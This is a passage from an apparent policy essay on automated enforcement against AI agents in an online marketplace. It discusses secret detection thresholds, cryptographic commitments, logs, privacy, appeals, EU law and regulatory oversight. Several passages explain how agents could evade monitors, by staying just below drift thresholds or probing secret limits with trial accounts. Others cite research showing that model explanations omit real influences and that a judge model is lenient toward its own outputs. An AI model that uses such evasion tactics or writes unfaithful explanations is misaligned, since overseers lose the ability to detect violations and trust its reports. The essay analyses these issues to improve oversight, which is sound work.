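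Economic theory also suggests that disclosure can improve enforcement. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) modelled a firm that decides whether to reveal its algorithm. They found that the firm gains from revealing it under a broad set of conditions, and that in some cases the algorithm becomes more accurate. This can happen even when the algorithm relies mostly on features that merely correlate with the outcome and that users can improve very easily. But users do not always gain. In the marketplace, for example, honest sellers might all have to pay for laboratory tests.

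Experiments with AI agents provide little evidence on whether disclosure leads to real compliance. In the collusion experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the rules and named the monitored categories in their notices, but their detector and their collusion score used similar data, so the score is weak evidence of real compliance. Yang, Wang and colleagues' simulated market is more informative, because agents there actually invented fewer claims after a note about their falling reputation. But a note prompting an agent to reconsider is very different from an exact threshold, which an agent could use to calculate how much it can get away with.

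Sometimes the operator can calculate this too. Alqithami assumes that attackers know the detection thresholds and may try to stay just below them. In the earlier drift detector example, buyers normally returned 2% of orders, the allowance was 0.5 percentage points and the threshold was 3 points. If that threshold stayed fixed, dishonest sellers who knew these numbers could hold the marketplace's return rate at 2.5% indefinitely without being detected, because the running total would never rise. They could also go above 2.5% temporarily, as long as the excess added up to less than 3 points before the rate fell back below 2.5%. With 10,000 orders a day, a steady rate of 2.5% would mean 50 more returns a day than normal. If that is too many, the operator should look for better evidence rather than rely on secrecy, because sellers might discover the threshold anyway.

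### Whether secrecy works

Some research finds that transparency leaves an algorithm's designer worse off. In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) define the price of transparency as the designer's cost when the algorithm is transparent, which allows users to respond strategically, divided by the cost when it is not. This ratio overstates the benefit of secrecy if users can also adapt to an algorithm they cannot see. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that they do, because opacity leads users to try to learn the algorithm and then game it.

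Suppose the marketplace's software penalises advertised discounts above a secret percentage. A dishonest owner could try a 50% discount on a spare account, then 25% or 75% depending on the result. Each trial halves the remaining range, so seven trials are enough to find any whole number from 1 to 99. An honest owner with one account cannot risk such experiments and may exceed the limit by accident. Secrecy works better if the operator has verified who owns each account, because every failed trial then counts against the same owner.

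Secrecy can also make it harder for the operator to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges a series of agents and updates its rule as it goes. Each agent can disguise itself in a limited number of ways. If an agent sees the current rule and knows that no disguise will work, it stays as it is, and the decision-maker observes its true features. But an agent that sees only past rules has to guess, and may disguise itself even when this does not help, so the decision-maker learns less from its mistakes.

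In the model, agents guess the current rule from a weighted average of earlier rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the next one. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is about the largest number of true profiles that can produce the same disguise.

These are theoretical worst cases, not predictions for a typical market. The model also assumes that some rule would judge every agent correctly despite the disguises. Once the decision-maker found that rule and kept to it, mistakes would stop whether or not the rule was secret, so the harm from secrecy occurs while the decision-maker is still learning.

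*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) describes a trade-off for randomized rules. Hiding the chosen rule prevents an adversary from selecting agents that are certain to fool it, but gives the decision-maker less control over how agents respond. Two of the proposed algorithms reveal the rule and occasionally accept everyone, which removes the incentive for agents to disguise themselves. A marketplace could learn from periods when it accepts everyone, but its buyers would have no protection during them.

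The case for secrecy is stronger when the software only selects cases for inspection. Cofone and Strandburg report that the US tax agency keeps secret both the formula it uses to choose tax returns for audit and the score it gives each taxpayer. A high score leads to an audit, in which the agency still has to examine the return. The marketplace could likewise keep secret what triggers a test of a watch, as long as the owner sees all the evidence used to justify any penalty.

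An operator's claims about gaming also deserve some suspicion. Cofone and Strandburg note that a decision-maker can respond to gaming either by hiding its algorithm or by investing in one that is harder to game. A laboratory test costs the operator money, whereas much of the harm from secrecy falls on owners who cannot find out why they lost their income.

### Proving that a secret rule stayed the same

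An operator that keeps a threshold secret could quietly relax it for a favoured seller. A cryptographic commitment makes this detectable. It works like a sealed envelope that the operator hands over now and opens later:

1. On January 1, the operator saves its rule in a file, adds a long random number and publishes a hash of the two together.
2. During the year, it applies the rule and logs every case and decision.
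3. On December 31, it gives the file and the random number to an auditor, who calculates the hash and compares it with the published one.
4. The auditor runs the rule on the logged cases and checks that the decisions match.

Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the rule. The random number also prevents guessing. Without it, a seller who knew everything except a threshold with 100 plausible values could hash each version and see which one matched. The operator cannot substitute another rule in December, because finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible.

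The 2016 blog post *accountable algorithms*, about research on this approach, uses "procedural regularity" to mean that an operator announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently. An auditor can check this without seeing the rule, because a zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* combines such proofs with commitments so that the public can verify that every decision followed the same policy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system for government records in which the records and rules stay secret, but anyone can audit the system and officials cannot backdate entries.

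A dishonest operator could try to get around a commitment by publishing hashes of several rules and later revealing only the convenient one, so it should have to publish only one hash for each period, and do so publicly. It might also leave a favoured seller out of the logged cases, so auditors need an independent list of sellers. If a threshold adjusts itself, as in Alqithami's framework, the operator should commit to the starting value and the update formula.

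A language-model verifier is harder to audit in this way because it may give different answers to the same question. The operator has to commit to the exact model version, instructions and settings, and keep them all available. If it rents the model from an AI company that later withdraws it, the auditor cannot rerun the decisions.

A consistently applied rule can also be unfair. An operator could commit to a rule that spares every seller paying more than $10,000 in fees, then apply it perfectly. The blog post describes procedural regularity as a basis for investigating other matters, such as discrimination. To detect the unfairness here, the auditor would have to read the rule or compare how it treats large and small sellers.

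### What a tamper-evident log can establish

A tamper-evident log lets others detect whether anyone has changed a record. Suppose a seller's agent logs that a watch passed a pressure test. A buyer complains, the verifier logs a clear violation, and the software logs a 14-day suspension. Every hash and signature could be valid even if the seller never tested the watch, the buyer lied or the verifier misread the listing. Even if the finding is correct, the log cannot show that 14 days is a proportionate penalty.

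Alqithami proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each log entry to show that it came from certified software. The proof would expose a forged logging program, but certified software will still record any false statement an agent makes.

The log may also be incomplete. To save bandwidth, Alqithami's monitoring software sends at most two records per step and drops the rest. A local buffer keeps the hashes of only the last 256 dropped records. If an agent did ten things in one step, the central log would be missing eight of them, and an investigator who came too late would not find their hashes in the buffer either.

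The servers also sign the records only every 256 steps, or about every 11 days if each step lasts an hour. Until the servers sign a record, the operator could alter it, and only someone with another copy would notice.

The operator can make the record more reliable by collecting evidence from parties with opposing interests. If the seller signs the listing and the buyer signs an acknowledgement of the same text, neither can easily invent a different version later. But someone still has to test the watch to establish whether it leaks.

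### The privacy cost of recording every action

Records of what agents do also reveal a lot about their owners. A shopping agent's log might show that its owner bought a pregnancy test, and a watch seller's log might reveal its suppliers and the lowest price it would accept. If the marketplace sells its own watches, it could use this to undercut the seller. Alqithami acknowledges the risk of such secondary use and recommends that operators assess it under European data protection law.

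Alqithami's main safeguards are keyed hashes, pseudonyms and an escrowed identity table. The table links each pseudonym to a real identity. Escrow means keeping the table separate from the log and opening it only under set conditions, for example for a regulator.

An ordinary hash offers weak protection when there are few possible actions. If an agent's action is to set a price between one cent and $1,000, there are only 100,000 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in less than a second to find the match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so only someone who holds the key can do this.

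The 40-byte records also contain each agent's reward as a readable number, because the detector needs it. In a marketplace, that number could be the profit on each sale. Pseudonyms may not keep it private. If a seller's public listing changes at 8:03, 11:47 and 16:20, and only one pseudonym has entries at all three times, a competitor with access to the log can match that pseudonym to the seller.

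Complete anonymity would defeat the purpose of the log. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that people must be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found that few documented systems reliably achieve all three. Escrow makes tracing possible without revealing identities to every reader of the log, but it protects owners from the operator only if someone else holds the table.

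Deleting data can also make decisions harder to contest. Alqithami advises operators to delete the raw records once the hashes are in permanent storage. A hash can confirm that an owner's copy of a listing is genuine, but it cannot recreate the listing if nobody kept a copy. It would be better to encrypt the readable records, open them only to investigate a case, and delete them once the deadline for challenging a decision has passed. The operator should log each deletion so that it cannot quietly remove inconvenient evidence. Accountable deletion is one of the properties of the protocol in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*.

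### Whether a written reason is the real one

Software can easily produce reasons for its decisions, whether or not the law gives an owner a right to them. Alqithami's framework attaches a plain-language rationale to each intervention, and Ye and Steinhardt's verifier wrote a short justification for each score. If ordinary code made the decision, the operator can state the exact ground, such as a return rate above the threshold, but a language model's explanation of its own decision may leave out what influenced it.

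Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The models were from early 2025, and answering a quiz is different from judging a seller, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that a verifier's explanation is complete.

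An explanation might also omit a bias. Pombal and colleagues checked models' verdicts against code and found that some models were lenient towards their own failed outputs. This leniency might never have appeared in a verifier's written reasons.

Alqithami suggests having a language model write explanations and using the hashes in the log to guard against invented events. The hashes can confirm that an event in the explanation matches a logged record, but not that the event led to the penalty.

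A better test is to change one fact and run the verifier again. Suppose the stated reason for a suspension is the word "waterproof" in a listing. An auditor removes the word and runs the verifier 20 times on each version. If it flags the original 19 times and the edited version 18 times, the word made little difference and the stated reason is doubtful. The auditor can test for influences that the stated reason omits in the same way. If the original listing is in Telugu and the verifier flags an accurate English translation only 4 times out of 20, the language probably affected the verdict.

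The suspension may be justified even when the stated reason is not the real one. If a laboratory finds that the watch leaks, the seller broke the norm, whatever led the verifier to flag it. But if the verifier flags leaking watches mainly when the listing is in Telugu, sellers who write in English escape a penalty for the same violation. The operator should therefore give the owner the evidence that the watch leaks, and let auditors test what influenced the verifier.

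## Appeals and the repair of mistakes

A laboratory report on a watch helps a suspended owner only if someone who can lift the suspension reads it. Contestation means challenging a decision before someone who can reconsider and correct it. Its five parts are notice of the decision, access to the evidence, a chance to answer, an impartial second decision, and a remedy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends similar elements, along with published deadlines, for any institution that governs people through AI. Abiri thinks accuracy is not enough, because people also judge power by whether they can follow the reasons for decisions and challenge the results.

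### A wrongly suspended seller

Suppose a seller's agent advertises a watch as waterproof, and the listing includes a photograph of the certificate from a laboratory that tested it. The verifier reads only text, so it finds no certificate and flags the claim. The software then suspends the agent for 14 days, which costs the owner $200 a day.

The software sends its notice to the agent, which has no instructions for handling it. The owner finds out four days later, when the sales income stops, and has already lost $800. The operator should have written to the owner directly and named the listing, the norm and the deadline for an appeal.

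Even where there is a duty to give notice, the owner may be unable to enforce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) distinguishes a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. Under North Carolina's framework for the state's own AI, agencies must notify people whom a system may affect, but the framework expressly creates no enforceable right. A 2024 US federal memorandum required both notice and appeal. Its 2025 replacement dropped notice and kept appeal, which is of little use to people who never learn that software was involved.

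To find the mistake, the owner needs to see the listing as the verifier received it, without the photograph. But the suspension may lock the owner out of the account that holds the listings and messages. If the operator kept only hashes, it cannot show what the verifier read. Data protection law sometimes helps people get such records. Uber drivers have used access requests under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026).

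The owner now has the certificate ready, but the software may have no way to accept it. In their simulations, Ye and Steinhardt gave the evaluating model the norms and the agent's recent actions, and instructed it to consider nothing else. That is reasonable in an experiment where nobody can appeal. An operator that copied the design would judge the seller without considering the certificate on which the appeal depends.

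The owner should also be able to answer personally. An agent might write a persuasive reply that cites a test nobody ran, and the owner would then have to explain that false claim, which is a real violation.

Running the same verifier again would probably repeat the mistake, since it would still find no certificate. A human reviewer can look at the photograph, but may simply approve the software's decision. Akhtar and Freeman point out in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) that one-click approval leaves no record of what the reviewer checked. In their design, a reviewer can accept, reject, change or add individual arguments, and the system stores each step. The marketplace could also ask reviewers to record their own finding before seeing the software's, and it should not pay them more for rejecting appeals.

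If the appeal succeeds, the operator can reinstate the agent with one database change, but that does not restore the seller's lost income, customers or search ranking. The operator should also restore the seller's reputation and correct the suspension record wherever it has shared it. Abiri wants remedies to fix rules as well as outcomes. In this case, the operator would need to update the verifier so that it can read photographs, and recheck every other seller it suspended for a missing certificate.

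The scheme that sorts disobedience into four kinds assumes that the enforcer never makes mistakes. It leaves appeals to future work, so an operator that adopted it would have to add a process for hearing appeals and repairing mistakes.

### Fast penalties and slow appeals

A forced patch in Alqithami's framework takes about 12 milliseconds to load, but appeals are much slower. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body for disputes with social media platforms, took 65 days on average to reach a decision (*Transparency Report*, 2026). At that speed, the watch seller's owner would have won the appeal 51 days after the suspension ended.

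An operator can narrow this gap in four ways:

- A provisional sanction takes effect at once, and a reviewer then confirms or lifts it.
- A delayed sanction takes effect only after the owner has had time to answer.
- Automatic expiry ends a sanction on a fixed date unless someone renews it.
- Compensation pays the owner for losses from a wrong sanction.

Whether to act now or wait depends on what each mistake would cost. At the medium threshold in the earlier example, the software flags 45 dishonest sellers and about 48 honest ones. If it suspends them all for two days while people review the cases, the honest owners lose about $19,200, or roughly $11 for each of the 1,800 misleading sales the suspensions prevent. For a cheap watch, it may be better to wait two days and refund the buyers.

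Refunds cannot repair every harm, and an operator cannot undo every penalty. The table gives an example for each combination.

| | The operator can undo the penalty | The operator cannot undo the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Refunds can repair the suspected harm** | Give the owner of a leaking watch two days to answer before imposing a fine | Delete an agent's stored memory only after a person has decided the case |
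| **Nothing can repair the suspected harm** | Stop sales of a dangerous charger at once and review the case within days | Stop sales at once, but remove the seller permanently only after a hearing |

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the harder an AI agent's action is to repair, the more independent review it should get beforehand. The same principle should apply to an enforcer's penalties.

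Whether the operator can undo a penalty depends partly on the owner. A large company can survive a two-week suspension, but a small seller that earns most of its income in December may go bankrupt before the operator lifts it. This is another reason to block only the disputed product during a review.

Delay gives a dishonest seller time to sell as much as it can and withdraw the money. The operator can reduce this risk by holding payments from disputed sales until the case ends. An honest seller then gets its money a few days late.

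Automatic expiry of a suspension protects an owner whose case nobody reviews. If the operator promises a review within three days and misses the deadline, the suspension ends. This is a good default for watches, but it would put a dangerous charger back on sale without a review. For serious hazards, a missed deadline should instead send the case to a named senior person, who must renew the block and give reasons. The software should also not be able to impose a new sanction on the same facts, because that would undo the expiry.

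Owners might offer to accept the risk in exchange for staying on the site. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) consider the related question of when a person may override a machine that refuses an order. They would generally allow it if the danger is to that person, who can accept liability, but not if it is to others nearby, who cannot consent. By the same reasoning, a watch seller could leave a deposit for refunds and keep trading during the appeal, but a charger seller could not.

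Of the four measures, only compensation repairs a loss after it has happened. It would also give the operator a financial reason to avoid mistakes. Paying 48 honest owners $2,800 each for a 14-day suspension would cost about $134,000, which might pay for a better verifier. However, the operator would then save money by rejecting appeals, so someone else should decide the claims. Payments should not exceed a seller's normal profit, or an agent could make itself look guilty during a slow week and collect more than it would have earned.

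### When agents flood the appeal system

Writing an appeal used to take a person some effort, which limited the number filed, but an AI agent can write hundreds in an hour. If each of the 93 suspended agents filed 100 appeals, a reviewer who handled 20 a day would need 465 working days to get through them, and honest owners would wait in the same queue.

If an appeal automatically pauses the penalty, dishonest sellers have the most to gain from the delay. The operator should decide separately whether to pause it, based on the harm at stake. It can also limit each verified owner to one open appeal per decision and require new evidence for another. A fee would further reduce the number of appeals, but it would discourage honest owners with little money. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms to warn people who frequently make manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop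 processing their complaints for a reasonable period.

Software can do part of the first review. Akhtar and Freeman describe a system that helps companies classify data from heating and cooling equipment. A model proposes a classification and gives its confidence. Only uncertain cases go to specialist agents, which argue over the classification. A person reviews every case before the system commits anything, and can send any case for full argument. The confidence threshold has a named owner, and the system stores the threshold with each decision it affected. The paper illustrates the method but does not test whether it improves decisions. Data classification also involves no accused party with a reason to mislead the system.

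The software could group duplicate appeals and look for evidence that settles a case. It might confirm the watch seller's certificate with the laboratory and recommend reinstatement within minutes. A forged certificate could return a dishonest seller to the site, so the software should contact the laboratory directly rather than rely on the document.

Software should not reject an appeal on its own. If the first verifier could not read an owner's evidence, the second may not be able to either, and a rejection would end the only process that could reveal the problem. People could also review a random sample of cases where the software recommended reinstatement.

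### What developers of agents document

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest items such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They asked whether a reader could tell how each system recorded, stopped, checked and repaired what its agents did.

One researcher coded each feature as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. "Present" required explicit evidence and enough detail to recognise what the feature did. For recovery, the source had to describe a way to undo, pause, compensate for or otherwise repair an effect on the outside world. Retrying the task did not count. Contestability required a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain review or a remedy, so a feedback form was not enough.

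| Feature | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A pause for review before an important action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The only clear case of contestability came from general work on designing contestable AI. None of the working agent systems described in the sources clearly offered a way to challenge the agent's actions.

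The review measures what developers publish, and some systems may have appeal procedures that their documentation leaves out. Researchers also have less reason to discuss complaints in a paper than a company does in its terms of service. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, so the shares do not describe agent systems in general. No second researcher completed an independent check of the coding. Still, 37 sources had clear records and only one had a clear route of appeal, a gap too large for a few coding errors to explain.

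The gap is worst for people who never delegated anything to an agent. Suppose a traveller's agent cancels a booking for two people. The second passenger never used the agent and cannot open its log, and may not know that an agent acted or which company runs it. Thirty of the 63 sources clearly recognised effects on such third parties, but the sources rarely described how those people would be notified or how they could complain.

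Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action an identifier, so that anyone it affects can report it without access to the agent. They also want the organisation to say who handles complaints and what remedies are available. In the marketplace, a suspended listing could display a case number and a contact address. A strap supplier that lost orders because of the suspension could quote the number in a complaint. The supplier need not have the same right to overturn the decision as the seller's owner, but it may have evidence that the reviewer lacks.

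### Rights that people hold now

European Union law gives people several rights against automated penalties, but it gives none to AI agents. An agent's owner has to claim these rights, and whether the owner can do so depends on who the owner is and what the penalty was for.

| Law | Who can use it | Main rights | Whether it covers a penalty on an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Individuals | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest certain fully automated decisions | Possibly, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual owner |
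| DSA, Article 17 | Individuals and companies | A statement of reasons | Yes, if the operator restricts the owner's account or content because of a listing |
| DSA, Article 20 | Individuals and companies | A free complaint to the platform for at least six months | Yes, for similar restrictions, unless the platform is small |
| DSA, Article 21 | Individuals and companies | Review by an independent dispute body | Yes, for the same restrictions, but the result does not bind the platform |
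| Platform Work Directive | People who work through a digital labour platform | Reasons, human review and a human decision on account suspensions | Only if the penalty falls on the worker, for example through their account |

Article 22 of the GDPR would not help a watch company, because the regulation protects individuals. A sole trader has a better case, since a suspension can remove most of that person's income. The article also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an operator may argue that it does not apply once an employee has approved the suspension. That argument is weak if the employee approves every suspension without reviewing it.

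The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped them by March. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had agreed its negotiating position in October and was about to enter talks with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

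The DSA fits the watch seller's case better. Article 17 requires the operator to state the facts behind a restriction, the rule it relied on, whether it used automation and how to appeal. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which cannot be made by automated means alone. This requirement would apply to the marketplace's first-stage review even when the software recommends reinstatement. Buyers who reported a listing can also challenge a decision to leave it up.

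However, these rights concern penalties for illegal content or content that breaks the platform's terms, so a suspension for using too much network capacity might fall outside them. Article 17 also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and the law's preamble mentions bots as a way of spreading it. An operator would be wrong to apply that exemption to every AI seller, because an honest agent with a single listing is neither deceptive nor high-volume.

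The 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation gives business sellers a right to be told why they were suspended, whatever the ground. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's reform would largely repeal the regulation because the DSA has made much of it redundant. Unless lawmakers keep the relevant provisions, a seller suspended for something other than its content could lose its clearest right to an explanation.

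The Platform Work Directive has the strongest protections. A human must make any decision to suspend a worker's account, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. But the directive protects people who perform work, so it does not protect an agent that sells watches for its owner. It could apply to a courier who uses an agent to choose deliveries and loses their own account because of what the agent did.

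Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia among the states with the required laws. In states without them, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

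### How often appeals succeed

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than a law. Those terms, like the marketplace's norms, are not law, but most of the decisions concern people's posts and not the conduct of AI agents.

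Success varies with the kind of complaint. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the Commission by Arimont (2026), cites a report by the organisation HateAid on how platforms handle illegal content. In HateAid's investigation, the share of successful internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

Independent bodies disagree with platforms more often. According to the Commission, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the nearly 3,000 decisions for which it could review the content between April 2025 and March 2026. It sided with users in 52% of cases about removed content and in 63% of cases about content that a platform had left up. Platforms therefore make mistakes both when they remove content and when they leave it up, so people who report violations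 need a way to appeal as much as people accused of them.

These figures do not show how often platforms are wrong overall, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Among the 93 suspended sellers, about 48 are honest. If everyone appealed and reviewers were always right, 52% of appeals would succeed. If all the honest sellers but only 15 of the 45 dishonest ones appealed, the rate would be 76%. If every dishonest seller's agent appealed automatically and half the honest sellers gave up, it would be 35%. The software would have made the same number of mistakes in all three cases, so counting successful appeals cannot replace checking a random sample of decisions.

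There is much less evidence on suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of the cases it had decided by the end of March 2026. It overturned about 35% of those suspensions. Platforms may have found it easier to supply evidence when they had a strong case, so the true share of wrong suspensions could be higher.

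When a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Such decisions made up 72% of its total. Although these decisions favour the user, no one has examined whether the penalty was right, and the platform is free to ignore the result. The centre does not receive consistent data on how often platforms comply. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, also identify platform participation and information sharing as limits on what dispute bodies can achieve.

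An appeal can work when the platform cooperates. In March 2025, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. The centre received the content in May and found that it did not break the rule. TikTok followed the centre's recommendation to restore the content and remove the strike against the account. The watch seller could hope for the same result only if the marketplace handed over the listing, including the photograph.

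## How public bodies can oversee automated enforcers

A successful appeal puts one seller back on the site but does not help sellers who never appeal. A reviewer who applies the operator's own rules also cannot decide whether the operator should have made them. Only a body with authority over the operator, such as a regulator, a court or a parliament, can decide that.

### Who may write the rules

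An operator's authority over other people's agents rests on the consent of their owners, who agree to the marketplace's terms when they open an account and can sell elsewhere if they dislike those terms. The operator also knows how sellers cheat and can change a rule within hours. But an owner who makes 80% of its sales on one site will accept almost any terms, so its consent means little. The operator's decisions also affect businesses that never agreed to its terms, such as a strap supplier that loses orders when the operator suspends a watch seller.

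A legislature has a better claim to bind people who have no real choice, because it answers to voters and its laws apply to every operator. But legislation is slow. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Statutes also won't settle details such as whether "safe for swimming" means the same as "waterproof", so someone closer to the marketplace has to write those norms.

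A theory by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast helps to explain how these levels fit together. They argue that a group has a stable order when its members punish the same conduct, which requires a shared institution that classifies conduct as punishable or not. Smaller groups can have their own institutions inside a larger one. For example, a religious community may shun a member for immodest dress, but the law does not let it abuse a child. A marketplace could likewise write its own rules about listings, within limits that public law sets for all marketplaces.

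In the basic version of the theory, ordinary members punish violators, even though doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. They keep doing this only if the institution's rulings are stable, clear, general and neutral. Modern states depend on cooperation too, because police officers, prosecutors and judges can refuse to carry out an order.

An operator needs hardly any cooperation from other people to enforce rules through an automated accountability layer. If it tells the software to suspend every seller that competes with its own watches, the software can do so the same afternoon. A few engineers might object, and sellers might leave if they have somewhere to go, but the operator does not have to persuade hundreds of enforcers that the order is legitimate. This is a reason for public oversight of automated enforcement in particular, beyond the usual worries about powerful platforms.

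### Letting the people affected decide

The people a norm affects could also decide for themselves. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a formal model in which they repeatedly vote on whether a deployed AI agent may keep running. Each verified person has an amount of "governance currency" and can spend it for or against the agent. The agent has none. The model adds up each side's support as

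S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the amounts that different people spend. In the paper's example, five supporters spend 4 units each and one objector spends 36. The supporters have spent only 20 units in total, but their support is (5 × 2)² = 100, against 36 for the objector, so the agent may run.

Chandra and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe this as filtering out wealth, since an objector who spent 101 units would have won alone. In general, one person can match n supporters who spend equal amounts by spending n times their combined total. Matching a crowd this way is expensive, but a rich objector could afford to match five people. A public body could remove most of the advantage of wealth by giving everyone the same amount of currency.

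An agent needs a larger lead to start than to keep running. Suppose it needs a lead of at least 50 to start and 20 to continue. The agent in the example starts with a lead of 64. If a second objector then spends 4 units, opposition rises to (6 + 2)² = 64 and the lead falls to 36, which is enough to continue. A third objector with 4 units raises opposition to 100, which cuts the lead to zero and stops the agent. The agent also needs a minimum level of support, and no vote can authorise one that lacks a safety certificate. Approval takes the form of a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, which the chip itself checks.

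The paper does not assume that commercial platforms would adopt this voluntarily. A regulator could require it, a cooperative could choose it because its customers are also its voters, or a laboratory could use a reduced version as an internal check. The model caps the liability of a company that stays within its licence, to make the requirement acceptable.

Chandra and colleagues limit the model to agents with a definable group of affected people, reversible effects, verifiable outcomes, and an impact that grows with computing power. The marketplace's enforcer fails the last condition. A suspension takes a single database change, so cutting the software's computing budget would reduce the number of checks without making any penalty milder. Stopping the enforcer would also leave buyers unprotected. Voting therefore seems better suited to choosing norms and thresholds than to switching the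 software on and off.

The main open problem is that the governed agent could manipulate the voters. An operator is well placed to do this because it could rank sellers that support its enforcer higher in search results. The model also relies on an outside system to confirm that each voter is a different human. Even an honest vote could be unfair to a minority, for instance if most sellers voted to ban agents that run on cheap models.

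A sensible division of responsibility would let the operator write the detailed norms and let representatives of sellers and buyers decide which kinds of error are more acceptable, as suggested earlier for the detection threshold. Public law would bind both, for example by banning discrimination and guaranteeing a right to be heard.

### Six tools of oversight

A public body that wants operators to respect such limits has six main tools.

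| Tool | What it would catch | Information it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Designs that cannot work fairly, such as a threshold that falls until honest agents trigger it | The norms, the software and results from realistic tests | The operator changes the software afterwards |
| Required records | Altered evidence and penalties without a reason | Every decision, with the version of the rules and software behind it | The records are false or incomplete, or nobody reads them |
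| Independent audit | Steady errors and unequal treatment | Confidential files and a way to find out what really happened | The operator recognises the tests, or the auditor wants to be hired again |
| Incident reporting | Sudden failures, such as a faulty update | Prompt reports that include the number of owners affected | The operator does not notice the failure, or calls it minor |
| Power to suspend the enforcer | Serious harm that the operator will not stop | Current figures on wrong penalties and on the harm that enforcement prevents | Buyers lose protection, so the regulator hesitates |
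| Liability | Losses that a victim can prove | The cause and size of each loss | Most losses are too small to sue over |

Approval works best for software that rarely changes. If the marketplace updates its verifier every month, an approval from January is weak evidence about the version running in June. A regulator could require the operator to keep 500 decided cases, rerun them after each update, and get a new approval whenever more than 10 results differ. The results should be compared with those of the approved version. If they were compared only with those of the previous update, five updates that each changed nine results could together change 45 without triggering a review.

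A duty to report incidents also needs a threshold, such as any fault that wrongly penalised at least ten owners. This would cover an update that suddenly made the verifier misread Telugu, but not the ordinary errors of a detector that works as intended, which only an audit is likely to reveal. At the medium threshold in the earlier example, the software suspends about 48 honest sellers each time it checks all 1,000, without malfunctioning.

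The power to suspend an enforcer is hard to use if the only options are on and off. Switching off the marketplace's software would save those 48 honest owners $9,600 a day, but it would also bring back 45 dishonest sellers, who mislead 900 buyers a day. A regulator needs intermediate orders. For example, it could let the software flag sellers but require a person to approve every suspension, or it could make the operator return to the last approved version. The operator would have to keep that version working and practise switching back to it.

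### An audit of the marketplace

The public body, not the operator, should choose the marketplace's auditor, although the operator can pay. Every six months, the auditor would:

1. have people rejudge a sample of decisions
2. plant test cases with known answers
3. compare error rates between groups of sellers
4. total the penalties and waivers
5. examine the decisions that the operator reversed
6. check every change to the rules and the software.

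Reviewers would do better to rejudge all 93 sellers that the software suspended and 100 of the 907 it passed than to take a simple random sample of 200 from all 1,000. The random sample would waste much of their time, because it would include only about 19 of the suspended sellers. In the final estimates, each of the 100 passed sellers would count for about nine. Two reviewers would judge each case separately, without seeing the software's verdict or the owner's name, and a third would settle disagreements. If the reviewers cannot settle a case from the records, the auditor should buy the watch and test it under water.

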